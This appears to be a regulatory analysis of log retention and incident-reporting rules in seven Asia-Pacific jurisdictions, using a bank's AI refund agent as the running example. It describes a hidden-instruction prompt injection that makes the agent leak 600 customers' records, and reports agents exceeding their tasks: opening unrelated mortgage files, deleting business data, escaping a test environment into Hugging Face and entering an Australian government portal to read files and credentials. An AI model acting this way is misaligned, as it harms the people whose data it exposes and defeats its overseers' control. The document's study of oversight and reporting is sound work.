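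The Directions require companies to keep logs "within the Indian jurisdiction". In its *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022), CERT-In says companies may store logs outside India "also", as long as they can produce them in a reasonable time. In the next answer, it tells service providers with users in India to maintain logs in Indian jurisdiction. Linklaters' *India new and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations* calls the answers unclear. CERT-In notes that the FAQs are not a legal document and don't change the law, so the Mumbai branch should keep a full copy in India whatever it stores elsewhere.

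India's privacy rules impose two separate duties to keep records for one year, both starting in May 2027. The first covers the logs a company needs to detect and investigate unauthorised access. The second covers personal data, traffic data and logs of processing, which the government may want for purposes such as national security. The company must erase the material covered by the second duty after the year ends, unless another law requires the company to keep it.

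#### China

China's Cybersecurity Law requires every network operator to monitor its network and keep the relevant logs for at least six months. The Shanghai branch will probably also need the three-year records under the Personal Information Protection Law, because card account details are sensitive data. That law doesn't specify whether the record must list each action or may describe the processing generally. The log rule doesn't specify where to store logs, but critical infrastructure operators must keep personal data collected in mainland China there. For other companies, sending a log with customers' details to a regional office counts as an export.

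#### South Korea

South Korea's standards describe an access record in more detail than any other binding rule in the table. The record must show who accessed the system, when and from where, whose data they handled and what they did. The two-year retention period applies to systems with data on at least 50,000 people, among others, so a large bank's Seoul branch would have to follow it. The AI Basic Act's five-year record-keeping duty probably wouldn't apply to the branch's refund agent, since refunds are unlikely to count as high-impact.

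### Where guidance fills the gap

The general privacy laws of Australia, Singapore, Japan and Hong Kong require companies to take reasonable, necessary or practicable security measures, but they don't set a fixed period for keeping system logs or say where companies must store them. A bank that couldn't tell which files its agent had opened would struggle to show that it had taken such measures. In each jurisdiction, the privacy regulator can demand relevant records during an investigation.

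A security manual from Australia's national signals agency recommends keeping logs searchable for at least 12 months, but it is written mainly for government systems. In Singapore, customers can ask how an organisation used their data in the past year, which gives companies a practical reason to keep logs for a similar period. A separate code covers logging on systems that Singapore designates as critical infrastructure.

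Japan's privacy regulator lists records of system use among its examples of good security. Its only fixed retention period, usually three years, covers records of personal data given to third parties, and normally doesn't apply to a vendor in Japan that only processes data for the bank. Hong Kong's ordinance requires a log book, but only for refused requests to see or correct personal data. Banks in all four places also have sector rules. Accounting law requires them to keep a record of each payment for years, but that record would show only that A$35 left the bank, not why.

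### Whether the rules cover prompts, tool calls and reasoning

Tool calls fit most easily within existing rules. When the agent reads a charge or issues a refund, a database or payment application handles the request, and CERT-In lists database and application logs among those companies should keep. It also expects companies to record unsuccessful events, such as a refund the payment system rejected. South Korea's access record would show whose account the agent opened and what it did there. China's rule on network logs clearly covers the connection between the agent and the payment system, but perhaps not the amount or the charge number.

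It is less clear whether companies must keep prompts. The Indian Directions don't specify which kinds of logs to keep, as Nishith Desai Associates' *Technology Law Analysis* notes. One could argue that "all" systems include the agent and therefore its prompts, or that a company complies by keeping whatever logs a system normally produces. From May 2027, India's privacy rules provide a stronger basis for requiring companies to keep prompts. A prompt usually contains the customer's name and complaint, so it is personal data even if it isn't a log. A company that deleted it after a week could breach the one-year rule.

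Under CERT-In's guidelines on AI security audits, issued on 4 November 2026, companies must keep their prompts, settings, training data and system changes traceable and open to independent checks throughout a system's life, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). They must also keep logs for 180 days and synchronise the clocks of all AI components. But Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) points out that the guidelines give no legal basis, start date or consequence for ignoring them. It is safer to treat the part about prompts as guidance, but the Directions already require companies to keep logs for 180 days.

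None of the binding duties in the table mentions a model's reasoning, so a bank probably does not have to record it. But once the reasoning is in a log, CERT-In can ask for it along with everything else. A bank that saves reasoning by default should assume that regulators, and possibly customers in a lawsuit, will read it.

### Retention settings for the bank's four cities

Suppose the bank keeps two records of each refund. The short entry is the one in the sample table. The full trace adds the text of the prompts, everything the tools returned and any reasoning. Leaving banking rules aside, the settings for the full trace could be:

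| City | Minimum in general law | Single regional policy | Local policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sydney | None fixed | 366 days | 90 days, by choice |
| Singapore | None fixed | 366 days | 366 days, by choice |
| Mumbai | 180 days; one year from May 2027 | 366 days | 180 days, then 366 |
| Shanghai | Six months | 366 days | 184 days |

The regional policy uses India's one-year rule, with an extra day for leap years. India's current 180 days would be too short to use everywhere, because six months is between 181 and 184 days and the Shanghai branch would delete its logs slightly too early. The table is based on the cautious reading that the whole trace counts as a log. In Shanghai, the bank could argue that it only needs to keep the connection records for six months and delete the prompts sooner.

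A regional policy would keep short entries for three years, the period set in China's privacy law, in case the records of processing required by that law have to cover individual actions. Three years is harder to justify in Mumbai, where the privacy rules will require erasure after one year. The branch could keep an entry longer if it formed part of the transaction records required by banking or anti-money-laundering law, but it would probably have to delete the prompts and reasoning.

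Even if the bank keeps all its logs for the same period, it can't store them all in one place. It must keep a copy of Mumbai's logs in India. If it sent Shanghai's logs to a regional store in Singapore, every customer named in them would count towards the 10,000 that trigger a government security assessment. The bank could use the same log format and software everywhere, store the logs locally and send its regional office only totals, such as the number of refunds and rejected attempts.

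### Long retention and data minimisation

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping no more personal data than a purpose requires. All seven jurisdictions have some rule on deleting data that a company no longer needs, though Japan only requires companies to try. These rules generally make an exception when a local law requires a company to keep data, so keeping records for 180 days in Mumbai and six months in Shanghai doesn't put the bank in breach of local privacy law.

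The conflict arises when the bank applies one country's retention period in another. Australia's privacy principles excuse a company from deleting data if an Australian law or court order requires it to keep the data, but an Indian rule doesn't count. If the Sydney branch kept full traces for 366 days only because Mumbai had to, it would have no good answer to a customer who asked why. The branch would need its own reason, such as investigating intrusions that take months to discover, and would have to show that it needed the full trace for this.

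Companies have asked CERT-In what to do when logs contain personal data protected by foreign law. CERT-In answered that existing duties of confidentiality still apply, which leaves each company to reconcile those duties with the logging rule. Singh (2022), in an assessment for the Internet Society, called the requirement to keep logs from all systems for 180 days overbroad and warned that it could make the internet less useful to people in India. The objection is stronger for agents. A firewall log mostly lists network addresses, but the full trace of an agent handling a bank complaint contains every word of the complaint, which may mention an illness or a divorce.

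Long retention also makes a leak worse. At 400 refunds a day, a thief who copied all the full traces would get 36,000 complaints if the company kept them for 90 days, and 146,400 if it kept them for 366. Google warns in its guidance on agents, which Bengio and colleagues cite, that logs become targets because they can contain sensitive tool parameters and users' inputs.

On the other hand, some problems show up only over a long period. An agent that wrongly refuses one claim in 200 from customers with foreign names could look normal in any given week. The bank can study such patterns from the short entries, which identify the complaint and the account by number. It would store the complaints themselves separately, let fewer people read them, and delete them earlier where the law allows.

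### Logs that nobody reviews

The bank logs each action after the agent has taken it, so even a perfect log doesn't prevent a wrong refund. The log makes oversight possible only if somebody reads it, or if software checks it and can stop the agent.

An October 2026 alert in CERT-In's *Advisories* describes AI agents that went beyond their assigned tasks during research and evaluation and accessed the live systems of Indian organisations. They used exposed credentials and overly broad cloud permissions to read business records, including personal data. None of the organisations noticed, and CERT-In learned of the cases from the AI developers, who had found the access in internal reviews. The 180-day rule had been in force for four years by then, so many of the organisations probably had some record of the logins. But a login with a valid credential looks ordinary unless someone checks what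 the account is reading and when.

South Korea is unusual in requiring companies to review their access records as well as keep them. Its privacy security standards, as issued in 2023, require a check at least once a month. A monthly check might catch an employee who looks up celebrities' accounts, but it is slow for monitoring AI agents. In one campaign by criminals using AI agents, India's CERT-In found that the time between first access and final damage had shrunk from days to a few hours.

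The bank can't have people read everything either. If a full trace takes five minutes to read, 400 refunds a day would require more than 33 hours of reading, or four full-time employees. More realistically, staff could read a random sample each week while software checks every entry against simple rules, such as one that flags any complaint for which the agent opened more than one customer's account. If the payment system holds the refund until an employee has looked at the alert, the log can help prevent a loss.

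## What must be reported when an agent causes harm, and how fast

Once the bank learns from a log or an alert that its agent has made a serious mistake, it may have as little as an hour to tell a regulator. The seven jurisdictions set very different deadlines and require companies to report different events. Most of the rules' drafters had hackers or leaks of personal data in mind, but an agent can do a lot of damage without either.

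### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty has six parts, which are easiest to see in one rule. In India, the CERT-In Directions set them as follows:

- Trigger, the event that makes an incident reportable: any of 20 listed types, including data leaks, unauthorised access and attacks on AI systems.
- Starting moment: when a company notices the incident or somebody brings it to the company's notice.
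- Deadline: six hours.
- Reporter: any company that notices the incident.
- Recipient: CERT-In, by email, phone or fax.
- Penalty: prison or a fine, although CERT-In says it will use this power reasonably and when a company deliberately fails to comply.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. In India, a company that doesn't notice an incident for eight months still reports on time if it does so within six hours of noticing. Singapore's three-day privacy deadline starts only when the company has assessed the breach and concluded that it is notifiable, so weeks can pass before the company reports it.

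More than one party may also have to report an incident. If a vendor's server leaks the bank's data, whoever notices must report it, and CERT-In says a contract can't transfer that duty. China's measures instead require companies to oblige security and maintenance providers, by contract, to tell them about incidents and help with the report, according to China Law Library's English translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

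A company may also have to report one incident to several bodies. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes parallel reports in India to CERT-In, the Data Protection Board, the agency for critical infrastructure and the regulator of the company's sector.

### Deadlines in the seven jurisdictions

The table gives the deadline for the first report to an authority. These deadlines are binding unless marked otherwise. Critical infrastructure duties apply only to operators or systems that the law designates.

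| Jurisdiction | General cybersecurity | Critical infrastructure | Privacy | Banks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | No general duty; 72 hours after a ransom payment | 12 hours after awareness if the incident significantly disrupts the service, otherwise 72 | As soon as practicable; up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach | 72 hours after awareness |
| China | 4 hours after awareness | 1 hour after awareness | Immediately; no number of hours | 2 hours, then a written report within 24 |
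| Hong Kong | None | 12 hours after awareness if serious, otherwise 48 | Voluntary | Promptly, under supervisory guidance |
| India | 6 hours after noticing | 6 hours, plus a report to the critical infrastructure agency | From May 2027, without delay, with details within 72 hours | 6 hours after detection |
| Japan | None | Set by government orders under the 2025 cyber response Act | About 3 to 5 days after awareness | At once, under supervisory guidance |
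| Singapore | None | 2 hours after awareness | 3 days after assessing the breach as notifiable | 1 hour after discovery |
| South Korea | 24 hours after awareness, for online service providers | Promptly; no number of hours | 72 hours after awareness | Without delay |

A short deadline doesn't necessarily make a rule strict, because the rule may apply only to very large incidents. China's four-hour deadline, for example, covers only incidents that are at least "relatively large", such as a leak of more than 1 million people's data, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). Other thresholds include a direct loss of 5 million yuan (about US$700,000) and, for critical infrastructure, a complete outage of 30 minutes or the loss of a main function for two hours, according to *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026),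 a guide from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO. JETRO thinks Japanese companies in China are unlikely to reach these levels, because they hold limited amounts of important or personal data.

Companies that do reach them have good reason to report quickly, because under the amended Cybersecurity Law a company can be fined 10 million yuan, and the individuals responsible 1 million, for security failures with serious consequences, such as a mass leak. JETRO also lists deadlines of 30 minutes and one hour for the two highest levels of severity, but in China Law Library's translation these apply to authorities passing reports to each other.

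Article 57 of China's Personal Information Protection Law requires a company to take remedial measures immediately and to notify the authorities and the people affected, however few they are. The company need not notify individuals if its measures effectively prevent harm, unless the authorities order it to.

India has a slightly longer deadline of six hours and hardly any threshold. CERT-In's answers to companies limit this deadline to certain groups of listed incidents, such as severe or large-scale ones, but these groups include data leaks of any size. Read literally, this requires a company to report within six hours if it sends a letter with one customer's balance to the wrong address. CERT-In repeated the deadline in its 2026 blueprint on AI and cybersecurity, according to Khaitan & Co (2026), so it remains current.

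Banks in India must also report cyber incidents to the Reserve Bank of India within six hours of detecting them, through its online supervision platform. That duty comes from directions dated 31 July 2026, which the central bank updated on 1 October, as its *Master Directions* index shows. The draft directions let branches of foreign banks depart from many provisions if they gave a good explanation, but not from the six-hour reporting rule. The Mumbai branch therefore can't use slower head office procedures to justify a late report.

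Singapore's one-hour rule for banks applies when a critical system failure or security breach severely and widely affects the bank's operations or materially affects its customers. Singapore's privacy regulator expects a report if a breach affects at least 500 people or is likely to cause significant harm. The privacy thresholds in South Korea and Japan are around 1,000 people, but a smaller leak can be reportable if it involves sensitive data or an outside attack. Australia sets no minimum number of people and requires a report when a breach is likely to cause someone serious harm.

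### An outsider's hidden instruction makes the agent disclose records

Suppose a fraudster sends the bank a complaint with hidden text, and the agent replies with the account details of 600 customers.

Existing rules handle this event best. In India, it fits at least two items on the list, data leaks and attacks on AI systems. CERT-In says the AI item covers attacks that use deceptive data to make a model malfunction, which is close to what the fraudster did. In Singapore, a leak affecting 600 people is large enough to require a privacy report. In Australia, serious harm is likely because a criminal has the data. In South Korea and Japan, the outsider's involvement probably makes the leak reportable whatever its size.

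China's four-hour reporting duty doesn't apply to a leak this small, but its privacy law and its rule for banks do. Hong Kong is the exception because its privacy commissioner only encourages companies to report breaches, and its binding ordinance covers designated computer systems, so a furniture shop there with the same leak would not have to tell any regulator.

A lawyer could still argue that the fraudster did not "access" the files, because the fraudster never logged in and the agent opened them with its own valid credentials. Privacy laws mostly avoid this problem because they also cover unauthorised disclosure. The argument is stronger under critical infrastructure laws, although the better reading is that a person who tricks software into opening a file has caused the access.

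### The agent exceeds its task with valid credentials

Now suppose the bank's agent, with no attacker involved, opens 3,000 customers' mortgage files for comparison while resolving one card complaint. Its login allows this. The data stays inside the bank, and an employee notices the access a week later.

In Singapore, the bank probably has nothing to report, because the data protection law does not require organisations to report unauthorised access or use that stays within the organisation, even if it involves 3,000 people. In South Korea and Japan, the reporting duties mainly concern data that has been lost, damaged or leaked to outsiders. Australia's privacy law can cover unauthorised access by insiders, but the bank would have to report only if serious harm was likely, which is hard to show if no person read the files.

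Cybersecurity law doesn't fill the gap. Singapore's and Hong Kong's critical infrastructure laws define an incident as involving an act done without lawful authority, and Australia's as involving unauthorised access, modification or impairment. But the bank itself gave the agent the login. Courts in the region don't seem to have decided whether software can lack authority to do what its credentials permit, so a company that would rather not report can easily conclude that its agent was authorised.

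India's definition fits better. CERT-In defines an incident as any real or suspected adverse event that violates an "explicitly or implicitly applicable security policy" and results in unauthorised access or use. If the bank's policy limits the agent to the account in the complaint, the agent broke that policy. A bank that never wrote down a limit would find it easier to claim that no incident had occurred, although the word "implicitly" weakens that claim.

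The same conduct is an ordinary intrusion if the agent enters somebody else's system. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dempsey, a lecturer in law at Berkeley, describes the incident in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* and adds that other leading developers have since reported similar behaviour, with one account putting the number of incidents in the tens of thousands. A victim like Hugging Face can recognise such an event as an intrusion, and so could the agency behind the Australian Medicare portal that an OpenAI agent entered. When a company's agent goes through the company's own files without permission, control has failed in the same way, but the company usually has no duty to tell anyone.

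Even a victim may not report an incident, because it may not have noticed it. The Indian organisations in CERT-In's October 2026 alert hadn't noticed the agents in their systems, so their six-hour reporting period didn't start until someone told them.

### The agent deletes business data

In the last case, the agent is clearing out duplicate files and deletes the bank's refund rules and six months of test results for its payment software. None of the deleted files mentions a customer. In a similar accident elsewhere, an AI system deleted all of a company's code (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*).

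Privacy law does not apply in any of the seven jurisdictions because no personal data is involved. India's general rule, which covered the previous case better than most, covers this one less well. Its list of reportable incidents does not include accidental deletion, and CERT-In explains "compromise of critical systems" as gaining control of a system without permission. If refunds stopped, the bank might have to report an incident affecting digital payments, but a manufacturer that lost its product designs could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report.

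Of the general cybersecurity rules in the table, only China's clearly covers an accident caused by an agent. DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) notes that China's definition includes harm from human factors, software or hardware faults and natural disasters as well as attacks. Small accidents are excluded, but the deletion would be reportable if it caused a direct loss of 5 million yuan or stopped critical infrastructure for long enough.

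For banks, financial rules cover much of what the other rules miss. The Reserve Bank of India's *Draft Directions (RE-wise)* (2026) define a cyber incident as an event that harms the security of an information asset "whether resulting from malicious activity or not", and a note includes IT incidents. Security includes availability and accuracy, so the loss of the refund rules would qualify. If the final directions kept this wording, the Mumbai branch has six hours to report the deletion, and the same applies to the incident with the mortgage files. Australia's standard for banks also covers loss of availability, even without an intruder, but the incident must be material. Under Singapore's rules, reporting depends on whether a critical system failed and how badly.

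The furniture shop has no such supervisor. If its agent destroyed its stock records, the shop would probably not have to report this in any of the seven jurisdictions, except perhaps in China if the loss was large enough.

### Small mistakes that add up, and near misses

Reporting thresholds can also miss harm that builds up gradually. An agent that sends 20 customers' details to the wrong people each day stays far below Singapore's threshold of 500 people on any one day, but its total reaches 500 on day 25. If one defect causes all of these mistakes, the bank should add them up, because treating them as 25 separate incidents would be hard to defend. The European Union's rules on digital resilience in finance explicitly require companies to combine incidents that share a root cause.

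*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in rules written specifically for AI. It applied its own criteria for escalating incidents to ten cases. One was an exposed database on a platform for agents, which had done little harm but could have done a great deal. Only the criterion for near misses picked it up. The incident rules in the EU's AI Act and California's frontier AI law mostly apply only after someone has been harmed. The cases show that rules written for AI can miss incidents involving agents, but not how often, because the researchers chose the cases themselves.

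Asian rules specific to AI currently add few reporting requirements. According to Wei and Heim, China's measures on generative AI require providers to report illegal content. That requirement doesn't cover a misdirected refund or a deleted file. Australia's proposed AI incident reporting could cover more.

### Monday, 09:00

Suppose the bank learns at 09:00 on a Monday that its agent has sent 2,000 customers' records to the wrong recipients in four countries. The deadlines depend on several assumptions:

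- The date is 7 December 2026 and the time is Singapore time, because the regional security team works there. It is also 09:00 in Shanghai, but 06:30 in Mumbai and noon in Sydney.
- The agent emailed the names, account numbers and recent charges of 500 customers in each country to other customers. The emails went out just before 09:00.
- No outsider was involved, and the bank's services are running normally.
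- Every branch becomes aware when the regional team does.
- The bank takes the cautious view that the leak is serious enough for each financial regulator.
- It finishes assessing the breach in Singapore on the same day.

| Deadline, Singapore time | Local time | What is due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 10:00 | 10:00 in Singapore | First notice to the Monetary Authority of Singapore |
| Monday 11:00 | 11:00 in Shanghai | First report to China's banking regulator |
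| Monday 15:00 | 12:30 in Mumbai | Reports to CERT-In and the Reserve Bank of India |
| Tuesday 09:00 | 09:00 in Shanghai | Written report to China's banking regulator |
| Thursday 09:00 | 12:00 in Sydney | Notice to Australia's banking regulator |
| End of Thursday | End of Thursday in Singapore | Report to Singapore's privacy regulator |

Two privacy duties set no deadline in hours. In Shanghai, the bank must notify the authorities immediately, and the customers too unless it can prevent any harm, for instance by recalling the emails before anyone opens them. In Sydney, the 30 days allowed for assessing a suspected breach would end on 6 January 2027. But the bank already knows that account details went to strangers, so if it also believes that serious harm is likely, it must notify the regulator and the customers as soon as practicable rather than wait for the 30 days to end. That probably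 means notifying them this week.

India's Data Protection Board isn't on the list because its breach rule doesn't start until May 2027, along with the Act's other main duties. After that, the bank would have to notify the Board and each customer of the same leak immediately, and give the Board the details within 72 hours, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*. On this timeline, the details would be due by Thursday at 06:30 in Mumbai. Failing to report could cost the bank up to 2 billion rupees.

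Several of the best-known deadlines don't apply. China's four-hour deadline would end at 13:00, but 500 customers is far below the threshold of 1 million. Singapore's two-hour deadline for critical infrastructure would end at 11:00 and Australia's 12-hour deadline at midnight in Sydney, but no essential service has stopped and nobody acted without authority. If a hacker had caused the leak through a designated system, the Singapore deadline could apply, as could Australia's 72-hour deadline for less disruptive incidents. The team may not know on Monday morning whether that happened.

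Reporting duties can also depend on how many of the customers are in each country. If 1,700 were in Australia and 100 in each of the other countries, the leak would fall below Singapore's threshold of 500, and the bank would have to assess whether it was likely to cause significant harm. A leak of account details may well meet that test. India's deadlines would stay the same.

Four of these reports are due within six hours, but the time difference leaves Mumbai staff less time to prepare theirs. If the branch opens at 09:30 local time, its staff arrive with three hours left. They would have none left if the emails had gone out overnight and monitoring software had raised an alert at 04:00 Singapore time that nobody read. The Reserve Bank's six hours run from detection, so a strict supervisor could say that the bank detected the leak at 04:00 and that the report was due at 10:00 Singapore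 time.

### Controls that a short deadline requires

The bank can't meet a one-hour deadline if it spends the first 40 minutes finding out who has the authority to decide. A workable plan for Singapore might allow 10 minutes to confirm the alert, 10 to stop the agent, 20 to count the affected customers, and 20 to decide on the report and send it. Each step depends on something the bank has set up beforehand.

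The first is an alert on what the agent does, since a failed login or virus warning would not have revealed this leak. Software could compare each email's recipient with the owner of the account it describes and hold the email if the two don't match. The Reserve Bank of India requires banks to run a security operations centre that monitors systems continuously, escalates unusual activity and establishes who did what, when and how. DSCI, an Indian industry body for data security, expects the six-hour deadline to push banks from manual reporting to automated detection and escalation. Automation makes sense for finding the incident and filling in the form, but a person should still read the report before it goes out.

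The bank also needs to practise shutting the agent down. China's reporting form covers what the company has already done and whether it worked, and a company still looking for its vendor's phone number would have little to report. A useful drill measures how long the bank takes to revoke the agent's access and stop queued emails without destroying the logs.

Somebody then has to decide whether to report. This person also needs the authority to stop the agent, because stopping refunds in four countries will annoy people, and a junior analyst may wait for permission. The bank also needs a deputy for each shift, because Singapore's deadline applies at night and on weekends too.

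The bank can also prepare by keeping a draft report for each regulator, with its own details filled in, and testing its access to each reporting channel. Its logs should let the team count affected customers by country within minutes. Reserve Bank of India rules require a way for employees, vendors and customers to report cyber incidents. The vendor's contract should require it to pass on warnings within an hour. A law firm's note on Mondaq recommends hiring lawyers and forensic experts in advance, on terms that let them start at once. JETRO suggests a drill at least once a year, with records to show the authorities. Once a year is probably too seldom for an agent that changes every few months.

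A bank with only a Sydney branch could manage without someone on call every night. If it learned of a leak at 18:00 on a Friday, its 72-hour reporting deadline would fall at 18:00 on Monday, and office staff could do most of the work. Once it opens a branch in Singapore, it needs someone on call every night. If both branches share an AI agent, that person will probably cover Sydney's customers too.

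### Are such short deadlines worth it?

Critics object that these deadlines force companies to report before they understand what happened. After an hour, the bank may not know whether a fraudster, a software update or a badly worded instruction caused the leak, and its count of affected customers may be wrong by a factor of ten. The people writing the report are often the ones who should be stopping the agent. PwC's *China's cyber reporting rule pushes limits of response readiness* (2026) ranks China's deadlines among the strictest in the world. The difficulty is real, although PwC sells help with such problems.

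A six-hour rule with no minimum incident size also burdens the regulator. It brings in many trivial reports, and an official who reads 200 notices about misaddressed emails may miss a serious incident.

The case for early warning is that a regulator can spot a problem shared by several companies when each company sees only its own incident. If a vendor's update makes agents confuse customers, every bank that installed it has the same defect, but each may think the problem is small and local. A rough report at 10:00 could let the regulator warn the other banks before their agents send the afternoon's emails, while a perfect report three weeks later would be too late. CERT-In justified its Directions partly by saying that information it needed for investigations was sometimes unavailable or slow to arrive.

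Agents strengthen this argument because they work fast and many companies use the same ones. They also strengthen the objection, since it can take days to reconstruct why an agent did something. Both sides can be right, because a company can send a warning first and explain the cause in a later report.

Companies cannot fully investigate a leak in an hour, and most of the rules with the shortest deadlines accept an incomplete first report. CERT-In lets companies report what they know and send the rest within a reasonable time. In China, the first report needs only the basic facts about the company, the incident, its effects and the response. The company must then supply the cause and the likely course of events within 72 hours according to JETRO, or 24 according to China Law Library, so it is safer to plan for 24. It must also submit a full analysis within 30 days of the end of the incident.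 Singapore gives banks 14 days to explain the root cause.

Fear of punishment is a better reason to worry about the quality of reports, because a company that expects a fine will have its lawyers remove useful details from the first notice. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries and found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the two aims often call for opposite designs. China tries to do both. It increases penalties when late, false or misleading reports cause significant harm, and may reduce or waive them for companies that took proper precautions and reported on time. Whether this produces franker reports depends on how officials treat companies whose honest first reports turn out to be wrong.

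On balance, a deadline of a few hours is reasonable for a short warning about a serious incident, or about a fault that other companies' agents may share, but it is hard to justify for a single misaddressed letter. India could improve its rule more by setting a minimum size for reportable leaks than by extending its six-hour deadline. Singapore could learn about more failures of control by removing its exemption for breaches that stay inside a company, at least for large breaches caused by software.

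## The OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government website

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, got into an Australian government website during an internal test. After finding out, OpenAI took about four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. The company apparently had no list of Australian regulators to contact, as a bank would after leaking customer data. The Australian government now plans a law that would make developers report such incidents quickly.

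### From June to September

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. The model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI gives its models research questions to train them to find and interpret published statistics. This one was asked to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

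Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises the best source for a timeline, almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance scheme.

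| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
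| 15 September | The agency confirms that the weakness in the portal is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have learned of it | 92 |

OpenAI received no alert in June. After its agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July, the company reviewed what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs and found the Australian case. ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026) reports that OpenAI explained the further delay by saying it was still establishing the facts and what information the model had accessed.

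Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in New York on 23 September. Five days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee on 6 October, when OpenAI conceded that it had botched the handling, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) puts it.

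### What is established and what is disputed

OpenAI and the government agree on the main facts. Without being told to, the model entered non-public parts of the portal without authorisation, read internal files and wrote files to the server. Neither side has found evidence that it saw anyone's medical records. Albanese said in September that the rest of the agency's network appeared unaffected, and in November he described the consequences for personal privacy as minor.

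OpenAI has contradicted itself on whether the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of this. On 24 September, ABC News quoted a spokesperson who mentioned aggregate health statistics and internal file names. But in its 28 September statement, OpenAI listed "internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics" among the things the model retrieved. This last version is probably the most accurate, because OpenAI had more time to investigate and no reason to make the incident sound worse. The statement doesn't establish what those credentials could open or whether the model tried to use them.

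The number of government sites involved is also uncertain. OpenAI's September statement covers four, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a later notice about a sixth. Of the four cases, only the one involving the Medicare portal was clearly a break-in. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents seem to have obtained only public material, and their attempts to get past access controls failed. They also retrieved survey statistics and configuration data from a Victorian health agency, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the agency meant to be accessible. A crime statistics tool in New South Wales returned technical data along with its public figures.

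### How far the case applies to company agents

This happened in a developer's test, so it is weak evidence about agents that companies use in their own work. A bank would normally buy a released model with its safeguards in place, and the refund agent in the earlier examples has no web browser. It is also hard to tell from one serious case among billions of runs how often agents do this. The rate could be tiny, or the review could have missed other cases.

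How the agent went wrong is more relevant to companies. The task was harmless and no fraudster had tampered with it. The agent had trouble finding a statistic and kept trying, and Albanese said it "didn't accept no for an answer". A refund agent that can't open a record might likewise look for another way to reach it. OpenAI's remedies included tighter network restrictions and more monitoring, the kinds of control Singapore's framework recommends to companies.

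Some company agents work on the open internet. The bank might use one to research new business customers on public registers, and the agent might get into the private part of a register. The bank would then be in OpenAI's position, with logs of an intrusion that the victim may not know about. The bank could also be the victim, and its first warning could be an email from a stranger to an inbox that staff check once a day, and perhaps not at weekends.

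### Who had to report under Australian law

Services Australia had some reporting duties, but they could start only once it knew about the incident. As a government agency, it must comply with the Privacy Act and, according to the national audit office (ANAO), a privacy code for agencies. If the agent saw no personal information, the Act's duty to report serious breaches didn't apply.

Government security policy separately requires agencies to report significant cyber incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate. This internal government rule carries no fine, but agencies accounted for 31 percent of the incidents reported to the directorate in 2022–23, according to the Australian National Audit Office. The critical infrastructure law probably didn't cover a statistics portal.

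OpenAI seems to have had no duty to report. The Privacy Act's duty falls on the organisation that holds the personal information, and the critical infrastructure duty falls on whoever is responsible for the affected system. The ransom rule applies to victims who pay. Criminal law prohibits unauthorised access to computers, but it doesn't require intruders to report themselves. The government evidently saw a gap, because the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked in its *Terms of Reference* for a review of the incident what AI companies should have to report.

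### Would another country have required a report?

Suppose the agent had entered a similar health statistics portal in China, India, Singapore or South Korea, and OpenAI had found out on 12 August. The following answers are analysis and not settled law:

| Jurisdiction | Would the developer have had to report? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | Probably not | The duty falls mainly on the operator of the affected network, and the incident would probably be too small |
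| India | Probably yes, within six hours | The duty covers any company that notices a listed incident |
| Singapore | Probably not | Cybersecurity duties cover designated systems and providers, and no personal data leaked |
| South Korea | Probably not, but arguable | The 24-hour rule covers online service providers, but seems to concern their own systems |

India's rule fits this case best because CERT-In requires companies to report incidents they notice, even on systems they don't own. Its list of reportable incidents includes unauthorised access, and the agency says the rule extends to foreign companies that serve Indian users. OpenAI's six-hour reporting deadline would have passed no later than 13 August, four weeks before it emailed Australia. The company could argue that the incident was too minor for the six-hour deadline, but a government agency would probably regard the loss of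 internal files as a data leak, which the deadline covers.

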